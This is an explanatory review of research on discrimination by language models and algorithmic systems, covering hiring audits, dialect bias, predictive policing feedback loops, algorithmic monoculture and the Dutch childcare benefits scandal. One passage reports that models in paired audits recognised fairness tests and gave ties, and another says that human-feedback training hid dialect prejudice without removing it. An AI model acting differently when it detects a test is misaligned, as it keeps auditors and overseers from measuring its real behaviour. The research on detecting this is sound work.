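Gao and colleagues found that most recent models preferred women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men, but they asked a different question and supplied more clues about gender. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, presenting the candidate once as a man and once as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic backgrounds. They left the candidate's past jobs, schooling and abilities unchanged, but varied the name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and descriptive wording that follows gender stereotypes. One candidate appears both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one.

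Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The result held under 48 ways of analysing the data. Differences by race were less consistent across models.

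The male versions had both male names and more assertive descriptions, so either could have raised the estimate. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and paired male names with female-coded wording and female names with male-coded wording. They tested four models, because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. With DeepSeek as the ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.47% and the male-coded wording raised it by 1.03%, so the name, title and pronouns accounted for 59% of the combined increase. They had a detectable effect in three of the four models as the ordinary recruiter and in one as the senior expert, while the wording had an effect in all four models in both roles.

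The wording of the descriptions may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, which both tested GPT-4o-mini. In Gao and colleagues' test, the model accepted women 1.85 points more often than men. In the main salary experiment, it estimated salaries about 1% higher for the male versions, but the researchers found no clear effect of the name line once they held the wording constant.

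The direction of measured gender bias can depend on which output is tested, even within one study. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave the same résumés to models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and asked separately whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women, but most recommended lower pay for them. The pay gap, averaged across industries, was under three cents on the dollar. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés. All five gave higher average scores to candidates with female names, although the difference for Llama 3.3 was not statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at scores or hiring decisions would conclude that such models favour women, and would miss the lower pay that most models in the first study recommended.

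Telling models that they held a senior role and had fairness training widened the salary gap for some and narrowed it for others. Telling them to judge by the name alone usually widened it. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the researchers added realistic context, and models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

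Several of these results describe models that few employers would choose today. Gerszberg and colleagues' experiments come from a 2024 thesis, and two of the five models Keita and colleagues tested are small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Percentages from older models are a limited guide to how a current product behaves, but a model's age doesn't invalidate a finding about how outputs and cues interact.

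### Dialect as a signal of race

A résumé or cover letter can reveal a person's background even when the name doesn't. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied how language models judge speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave models sentences such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same thought in standard English, then had them predict what each speaker was like, without mentioning race.

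The twelve models Hofmann and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people, including in a 1933 survey. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Yet most of the models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. This contrast was sharpest in the two models trained with human feedback, and the researchers concluded that such training had hidden the prejudice without removing it.

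Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a similar test on nineteen newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All nineteen judged people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. All nineteen also judged the writer of a text in African American English less hireable than the writer of the same text in standard English, by about 30 points on average. The dialect test used only fifteen short introductions to measure hireability, so the size of the gap could change with other texts.

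Törnberg suggests that companies have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. Bias by name is easy to test by swapping Emily for Lakisha and comparing the scores, but a penalty for dialect is harder to spot. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment did not examine how the companies trained their models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes two other possible causes. Developers' filters for cleaning training text remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of the documents in some collections. The programs that score a model's answers during post-training also tend to give the dialect lower scores.

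Hofmann and colleagues found that a general dislike of non-standard writing did not adequately account for the stereotypes. They tested this explanation with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors. If a job requires formal writing, an employer might still defend giving informal writing a low mark, but would find it much harder to justify concluding that the writer is lazy.

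Comparing candidates directly can make the bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets in the two dialects for qualities such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects grew when the models rated both versions of a tweet together. Recruiters who ask a model to rank applicants are asking for a similar comparison, so a test that scores applicants one at a time could underestimate the bias.

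### The models of autumn 2026

Two audits from autumn 2026 tested newer systems. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models gave ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings in hiring, lending and emergency medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and names from another group showed a statistically reliable difference. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names.

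The study also found a weakness in ordinary paired audits. When the models were shown one application under four names side by side, they always declared a tie, as they did when applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. A tie in such an obvious test reveals little about how a model would rank real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them, so that no single request looked like an audit.

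To check their method, the researchers also added disparities of known size to some rankings. The method found the large ones but could not reliably detect the smallest. For hiring, additional tests ruled out a penalty of more than about a twentieth of a ranking place for Black names. The evidence for lending and medical care was less precise, and the study did not test dialect.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 résumés for eleven jobs. They found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or region of origin on scores or ranks. But when they ran the unchanged résumés seven times, an average run left out 30% of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five candidates and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, partly because of ties at the cut-off. Changing a candidate's apparent background altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the unchanged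 résumés did, or less.

This much random variation would make a small bias hard to see. The study also tested JEV, a system that returns a decision without writing any text. JEV gives almost the same scores each time, so the researchers could detect effects as small as a quarter of a point out of 100, in favour of Black names over white ones. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names for most groups, so their results may also depend on which names they picked.

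A screening tool can treat candidates even-handedly and still judge them poorly. On a separate set of résumés labeled for suitability, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54% of the suitable candidates. If an employer had to defend such a tool as job-related, showing that it ignores names would not help much.

### How long a test result lasts

Suppose an employer had audited GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023, found the two-point gap against Black applicants and adjusted the scores to cancel it. If the employer later switched to Llama-3.1-8B and kept the adjustment, it would widen that model's three-point gap against white applicants to about five points. The adjustment might itself be disparate treatment, and an employer relying on the original audit would have no reason to suspect a problem.

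A test done once can therefore mislead even if the auditors did it well. Its result applies only to the model version, instructions, question and signals of identity they tested. An employer that changes any of these needs to test again. It also needs to run identical requests several times to tell bias from ordinary variation. Ul Haq and colleagues recommend repeating audits after every model update and using data from the employer's real applicants, since invented résumés with a changed name leave out most of the ways real ones differ.

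## How many separate decisions harden into structural inequality

Most audits of language models test one decision at a time. A small gap in such a test, such as two percentage points, can persist or grow if today's decisions supply the data for tomorrow's, if many organisations make the same mistakes, or if a system passes on disadvantages that people already had. An applicant who misses one interview can apply elsewhere, but that helps less when other employers make the same mistake. More of the evidence comes from simulations, which show what could happen under stated assumptions, than from records of real decisions.

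### When decisions create the data

Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, with the same amount of crime. Police used to patrol East more heavily, so 60 of the 100 crimes on record come from East and 40 from West. The department now assigns 100 patrols a week in proportion to these records, and each patrol has a one-in-ten chance of finding a crime in either district. In the first week, the 60 patrols in East find about six crimes and the 40 in West find about four, which brings the records to about 66 and 44. East still accounts for 60%. The data will seem to confirm week after week that East has 50% more crime than West.

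The gap grows if the department instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. East then gains ten records a week and West gains none. After ten weeks, East accounts for 80% of the records, although crime in the two districts is still equal.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined whether something similar could happen in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police records, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

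Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police, on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, despite roughly equal drug use. In a further run, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already flagged.

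No Oakland officer acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews of such software were rare because companies had not released their raw data. Some readers asked whether the findings still applied, since PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) answered that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language.

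Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the process as an urn with red balls for crimes recorded in one district and black balls for crimes recorded in the other. Each day a randomly drawn ball determines which district the only officer visits, and the ball is then returned to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the original records and on luck, so the officer can keep visiting one district more often than the other.

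When police send patrols where more crime has been recorded, a slight difference in crime between two districts can eventually send every patrol to one of them. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in the first district and 11% of the time in the second. If each district gets 50 of 100 patrols, the expected finds are 5 and 5.5, so the second district supplies 52% of the new records. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would also give it 52% of them. But the additional records attract more patrols. Once the second district gets 60 patrols, they find an expected 6.6 crimes, against 4 in the first, and it supplies 62% of the new records. Its share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, so it keeps gaining patrols, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it eventually gets all of them. Counting crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it.

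Their correction is to discard a share of each district's patrol-discovered crime records equal to that district's share of patrols. Suppose patrols find crime at a rate of 10% in both districts, and police make 900 of 1,000 patrols in East. They find 90 crimes there and 10 in West. The department discards 90% of the East records and 10% of the West records, which leaves nine from each. A department could do this without altering the forecasting software. In simulations of Oakland's two areas with the most recorded incidents, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to one area, while the corrected urn sent close to 56.7% of patrols there, the share that matched the estimated crime rates. The method assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop people more readily in East, even the corrected records will exaggerate crime there.

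Lending has a version of this problem that is harder to correct, which researchers call selective labels. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. The bank in the earlier example used a model that approved every applicant from North and none from South. If 90 of the 100 applicants it refused would have repaid, its data would never show it. If borrowers default, the bank will notice and become more cautious, but it won't find out about the good borrowers it turned away. Ensign and colleagues note that employers also learn only about the people they hired.

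The bank has no loans in South, so discarding or reweighting records cannot solve this. To find out whether its model was wrong, the bank would have to approve a few applicants it would otherwise refuse and accept some losses.

### Many employers, one screen

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently. The chance that all ten reject a given person is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use one identical screening tool, anyone who fails once fails every time, so half of all applicants get no interviews. In both cases, each employer interviews half its applicants and the average applicant gets five interviews, so an auditor who examined only one employer would see no difference.

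Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision makers use the same system, or systems that make the same errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures its effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For the ten employers, this ratio is 512.

In experiments on credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, despite similar accuracy. Building systems from a shared pretrained model had mixed effects, and for images it reduced the overlap in failures, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The repeated failures were more concentrated on particular individuals than on racial groups, so a test that only compares groups could miss them. These results come from research datasets, not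 from systems in use.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), philosopher Kathleen Creel and law professor Deborah Hellman argued that arbitrary exclusion can be wrong even if it does not single out a protected group. In their view, it is not usually a serious moral problem when one employer rejects someone for an arbitrary reason, such as a quirk in its training data, but it becomes one when the same reason shuts that person out of a broad range of opportunities. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite the case of Kyle Behm, who kept being turned down for jobs and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

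Hedden and Raghavan nonetheless doubt that monoculture increases exclusion in general. The 50% in the example depends on every employer keeping the same pass mark regardless of its vacancies. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking, because an employer that loses its first choice moves on to the next name. Varied rankings can also exclude people, since a candidate whom every employer ranks second may lose to a different rival each time. They also find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to shut out a whole race or sex more often, and they suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm determines the results.

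This answer works well where the number of places is fixed, but less well for lending, because banks that all adopt the same cautious score may make fewer loans in total. The same people may also lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan expect rankings to change, because any decent algorithm will take account of recent performance and new credentials. But an algorithm that penalises gaps in employment will rank someone lower the longer they are out of work.

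Employers can also lose when they all use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. They proved that, under certain assumptions about ranking errors, for some level of accuracy each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms would make better hires overall if both used their own recruiters.

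A small example shows how this can happen. Take three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. The algorithm does the same but is correct 53% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they leave out the candidate it ranks last, who is worth 0 when the ranking is correct and 5 on average when it is random. The expected value of the two people hired is therefore

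15 − (0.47 × 5) = 12.65.

With separate recruiters, four cases are equally likely. On average, the person left out is worth 0 if both rankings are correct, 2.5 if only the first firm to choose has a correct ranking, 1.67 if only the second does, and 5 if both rankings are random. The average across the four cases is 2.29, so the firms hire people worth 12.71 in total. The second recruiter sometimes hires a good candidate whom the first overlooked.

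The loss in this example is under half a percent. If the algorithm were correct 60% of the time, the total would rise to 13, and sharing the algorithm would beat using separate recruiters. The theorem proves that a loss can occur, but not that it is common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a different hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

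### How often the same people lose

The best evidence from actual decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The software declined to recommend 42% of applications on average, and employers probably rejected most of these without a person reading them. For every number of applications the researchers examined, more people received no recommendations at all than would have if the decisions had been independent. The most striking figure is that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were turned down for all ten, but only 522 people applied for that many. The result for four applications is more solid because it covers more than 35,000 people.

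For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies, treating similar applications as if one person had sent them. These applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would have been if each company had decided independently. The companies used a mixture of people and software, but they also offered different jobs in different places, so the contrast does not prove that the shared vendor caused the excess of total rejections. The researchers also could not tell how well the rejected applicants would have done the work, and some may have been unsuited to every position they tried for.

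The records also show that combining employers' results can hide a disparity. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 80% for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

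To find out whether applying more widely would have helped, the team had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models would have recommended each applicant. In a more realistic simulation, applicants applied only to positions linked to their original choices by having applicants in common. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

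Employers could try to avoid monoculture by using language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this provides less variety than it seems to. The study compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had made them. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this, since good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement, although some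 of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Bone and colleagues ran a similar test with invented profiles, counting a candidate as excluded if at least nine of ten models usually preferred the rival. The table compares these simulations with records of real decisions. Its figures for independent decisions are rough calculations from average rejection rates, except for the 108 companies.

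| Setting | Type of evidence | Shut out everywhere | Expected from independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics, four applications each | Observed, real applicants | 10% | about 3% |
| 108 large companies, four applications each | Observed, fictitious applicants | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 20 firms using randomly chosen language models | Simulated | about 20% | 0.3% |
| Ten language models after post-training, at least nine against | Simulated | 17.3% | about 1% |

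Before post-training, the models in Bone and colleagues' test excluded only 5.6% of candidates. Post-training raised that share mainly because the models then rated qualifications more similarly, which is presumably what employers want. But the models also shared a bias toward younger candidates, so they excluded 20.1% of the older profiles and 14.5% of the younger ones. An employer that tested only its own model would have seen that model's age bias but not how often other employers' models rejected the same people.

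### Unequal starting points

A system can also reproduce inequality when its error rates are the same for every group. Suppose a college uses software to select students for a nursing course. Of 100 applicants from well-funded schools, 60 would pass the course, and of 100 from poorly funded schools, 30 would. The software accepts 90% of those who would pass and 10% of those who would fail, whichever kind of school they attended. It therefore admits 58 applicants (54 + 4) from the well-funded schools and 34 (27 + 7) from the others. The difference in schooling becomes a difference in qualifications and then in pay, which affects where people can live and which schools their children attend.

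In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe object that common definitions of fairness accept such outcomes. If fairness means equal treatment for people of equal merit, and merit means usefulness to the decision maker, then inequality that follows from unequal merit appears legitimate. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly and maximised its profits could satisfy the definition while widening the gap between rich and poor. Kasy and Abebe would also ask how a system changes the distribution of welfare, and who has the power to choose its objective. In the nursing example, someone decided that the college should look for applicants likely to pass rather than those who would gain most from the teaching.

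Ben Green's related complaint in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) is that researchers too often judge a single decision in isolation, when they should also examine the social hierarchies behind it and how much depends on it. On this view, the college might do more good by adding a preparatory year than by adjusting its software.

Ferrara likewise criticises fairness metrics for treating people as isolated data points, but he is more concerned with networks and rankings than with power. He gives the example of a route planner that improves traffic overall but diverts passing customers from businesses in certain neighbourhoods. A designer could measure that effect and change the routes, but Kasy and Abebe's question about who chooses the objective is harder to answer with a better metric.

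One reply to the structural critics is that a developer can be held responsible only for what it controls. The company that built the nursing software did not underfund the schools and cannot repair them. If the law made it responsible for every earlier injustice, it could not know when it had done enough, and it might avoid serving colleges whose applicants made its figures look bad. A lender that approved loans people could not repay, to compensate for past disadvantage, might leave them worse off. Governments can address these inequalities through taxes and school budgets, and voters can hold them accountable for the results.

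This argument is persuasive about school funding, but developers and deployers control more than the formula that produces a score. The makers of the hospital software could choose a target without treating low spending as good health. A police department can correct its records before using them, and a lender can pay to check its refusals.

Responsibility for monoculture is harder to assign. Bone and colleagues argue that individual employers can hardly detect the problem, let alone solve it. They want regulators to run standardised audits that compare biases across firms. Young thought that everyone who takes part in a harmful process shares responsibility for it, and that view may suit this case better than blaming one employer. Even so, some participants can do more than others. An employer cannot see how its applicants fared elsewhere, but a vendor with 156 clients holds the scores from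 all of them and could count the people its software never recommends.

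## What discriminatory systems do to public trust

One argument for early safeguards is that discriminatory systems damage public trust. If they do, distrust could add to the disadvantages that accumulate through many decisions. A mother who no longer trusts a benefits office, for example, may stop claiming money her family is entitled to. There is less direct evidence that these systems damage trust than that they discriminate.

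### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To trust someone is to accept being in their power because you expect them to act competently and fairly. Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't require trust. A parent who cannot afford childcare without a state benefit relies on the benefits office whether or not she trusts it, so applications can hold steady while trust collapses. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, and it depends on how a person or institution behaves, whatever people believe about them.

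What people stop trusting also matters. A rejected job applicant might lose trust in one screening tool, in the employer that used it, or in AI generally. He might also decide that the software was fine and the employer misused it.

Discriminatory systems could reduce public trust in several ways. People often accept an unfavourable decision if they think the procedure was fair, so learning that their nationality counted against them may hurt more than the refusal did. Without an explanation or an appeal, they can't find out whether someone made a mistake. If officials deny the discrimination and evidence later contradicts them, people have reason to doubt the officials' other statements. The people affected may then avoid the service and miss any later improvement.

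### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a state benefit towards the cost of childcare. The benefits office pays in advance and checks later, so an error can lead to a large demand for repayment. From 2011, politicians pressed the office, then part of the tax administration, to pursue fraud harder. The pressure grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

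In 2013 the office began using a risk classification model, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see which indicators had produced a score. During the check, the office could hold back payments and ask the family for documents.

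One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk but could not produce a high score by itself. Nationality has some legitimate relevance because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model didn't check whether they did. The authority concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information and that the indicator was discriminatory. It confirmed that the office had used the indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, though the tax administration said the use began in 2013. The office dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

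The government later acknowledged that nationality had also entered the model through the age of an applicant's citizen service number. Immigrants receive this number only when they arrive, so its age can act as a proxy for nationality. The office did not approve a data protection impact assessment for the model until March 2021, about eight years after the model came into use.

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality simply as Dutch, although people often say it penalised dual nationals. But the office unlawfully kept data on second nationalities and also used nationality outside the model to look for organised fraud. In two investigations, staff responded to a tip by requesting data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The authority found this use of nationality discriminatory too.

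The model only selected families for checking, and much of the harm came from what officials did next. Under the office's all-or-nothing approach, a family that received €9,000 and could not document €300 of its own contribution might have to repay all of it. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reported that the tax authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most had low incomes, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately harmed. In its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty called the model a small but important part of the scandal.

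The tax administration also misinformed the data protection authority. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the benefits office's director admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax administration had misled investigators several times, as Nextens reported in *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

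The national ombudsman had already criticised the office as disproportionately harsh in 2017. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month.

### Compensation in late 2026

Nearly six years later, the state is still compensating families. It has completed almost all its full assessments of parents' cases, according to the government's half-yearly report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), but many parents are waiting for additional damages. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675, Dagblad010 reported in *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer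 in* (2026).

The state also wrongly paid at least 20,000 parents €30,000 or more in compensation, according to sources of the newspaper NRC cited in *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026). Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The finance ministry is not reclaiming the money.

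Child protection authorities had removed children from some of the affected families. The government had promised to reassess all these cases but will not do so for now (EenVandaag, 2026, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*), so it remains unclear how many removals the debts helped to cause. The children of one affected parent took the state to court in The Hague, which held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. Three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling, which was published on 25 November 2026 (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

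### Did the scandal reduce trust?

Trust in Dutch political institutions did fall. In the annual survey by Statistics Netherlands, trust in parliament jumped in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and dropped steeply over the next two years. The timing fits the scandal, but also other explanations. In many countries, trust rose early in the pandemic and later faded. The Netherlands also had long disputes over lockdowns and a record wait for a new government after the 2021 election. Rutte's party again won the most seats in that election, two months after the resignation.

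A national average cannot separate these causes. A better test would follow affected families and similar unaffected ones from before the scandal became public. Even then, a larger fall in trust among the affected families might reflect the debts or the denials as well as the discrimination.

Parents in the compensation scheme can claim additional damages through the foundation or the finance ministry's website. Both apply the same principles, and parents can get an offer through the website in a month, about a third of the time the foundation takes. Yet Dagblad010 reported that four out of five parents choose the foundation. Some may not want to deal with the ministry again, but parents may also choose the foundation simply because it lets them tell their story to someone.

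Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an automated system can do similar damage without singling out a protected group. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a simple calculation to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would spread her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was claiming. Unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government might demand money she did not owe.

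Robodebt's method was unlawful, and it hit poor people with irregular work hardest. In 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had made many people "feel like criminals". If Robodebt reduced trust in the government, it was probably because people were falsely accused and had to disprove the accusations. The same things happened in the Dutch scandal, which makes it harder to tell how much of any lost trust there was due to discrimination.

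### Experiments on discrimination and trust

Experiments can isolate the effect of discrimination on trust, though usually by asking people about invented cases. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect most directly. It asked 1,193 Americans about an algorithm that recommends which applicants to interview or which defendants to release on bail. Some participants learned that the algorithm favoured historically privileged groups, and others learned nothing about how it treated groups. Those who learned of the discrimination trusted the algorithm less, by 1.24 points for hiring and 0.92 points for bail on a scale from 0 to 6. These differences are substantial, but they concern trust in the algorithm, not in the employer or the court.

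In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because women's applications got lower ratings at the first stage. Half the participants read that a human recruiter gave the ratings, and the other half read that an algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 in the recruiter group and 61.1 in the algorithm group.

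Researchers often divide such a difference by the typical spread of people's answers to compare studies that use different scales. Here the spread was about 29 points, so the effect was 12.3 / 29 = 0.42, which is conventionally considered small to medium. The effect was 0.26 in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the difference.

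A company might therefore face less public pressure over a biased algorithm than over a biased recruiter. In another of the team's experiments, people were also less likely to hold the company legally liable for the algorithm's bias. But participants were still very angry about the algorithm, and people can distrust something without being angry at it, as they might a faulty thermometer.

The results also depend on the target of the anger. Before hearing of any discrimination, participants in Bigman and colleagues' research were already angrier at the company if it screened applicants with an algorithm. After they heard of it, their anger at the company did not differ significantly depending on whether it used an algorithm. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reported the opposite result. In its four studies, people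 thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

People may forgive an algorithm's failure and still expect other algorithms to fail. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about errors in government services rather than discrimination. In one study, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated disability benefits in Michigan. Those who read about the algorithm thought it more likely that an algorithm in their own state would also make mistakes, and were less willing to apply for benefits there. The studies found that people see algorithms as more alike than human officials, so they infer more about the rest from one failure.

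The table puts the main results on the same scale. The figures for Lima and colleagues are calculated from the variation they reported.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues, hiring | Discriminatory algorithm, or no information about groups | Less trust in the algorithm | 0.8 |
| Lima and colleagues, bail | Same | Less trust in the algorithm | 0.6 |
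| Bigman and colleagues, United States | Discrimination by an algorithm or by a person | Less outrage at the algorithm's discrimination | 0.42 |
| Bigman and colleagues, United Kingdom | Same | Less outrage at the algorithm's discrimination | 0.26 |
| Longoni and colleagues, disability benefits | Failure by an algorithm or by a person | Less willingness to apply after the algorithm's failure | 0.27 |
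| Longoni and colleagues, family benefits | Same | Less willingness to apply after the algorithm's failure | 0.55 |
| Longoni and colleagues, child protection | Same | Less trust in another agency using an algorithm | 1.13 |

The last figure is the largest, but every participant in that experiment read about a failure, so some of the gap may come from a general dislike of police using algorithms to monitor child abuse. The figures for benefits describe what people said they would do. On average, those who read about the failed algorithm in the disability study still said they were more likely than not to apply.

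Other research also suggests that people care about explanations and appeals. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people in the United Kingdom about AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of efficient AI increased trust in government but made people feel less in control. When the descriptions emphasised that officials could not understand the system, the government could not easily stop using it, or citizens could not challenge its decisions, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. An opaque system could therefore reduce trust in an agency even if it treats every group equally.

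### Who loses trust

In the 2025 surveys by Lima and colleagues, white and non-white participants did not differ detectably in their trust in the discriminatory algorithm, although one might expect the groups that suffer most from discrimination to react most strongly to it. Liberals judged the algorithm more harshly than conservatives, but both disapproved. The participants were judging a hypothetical system, though, and were not told which groups it favoured. People who have lost a job or a benefit because of such a system may react differently.

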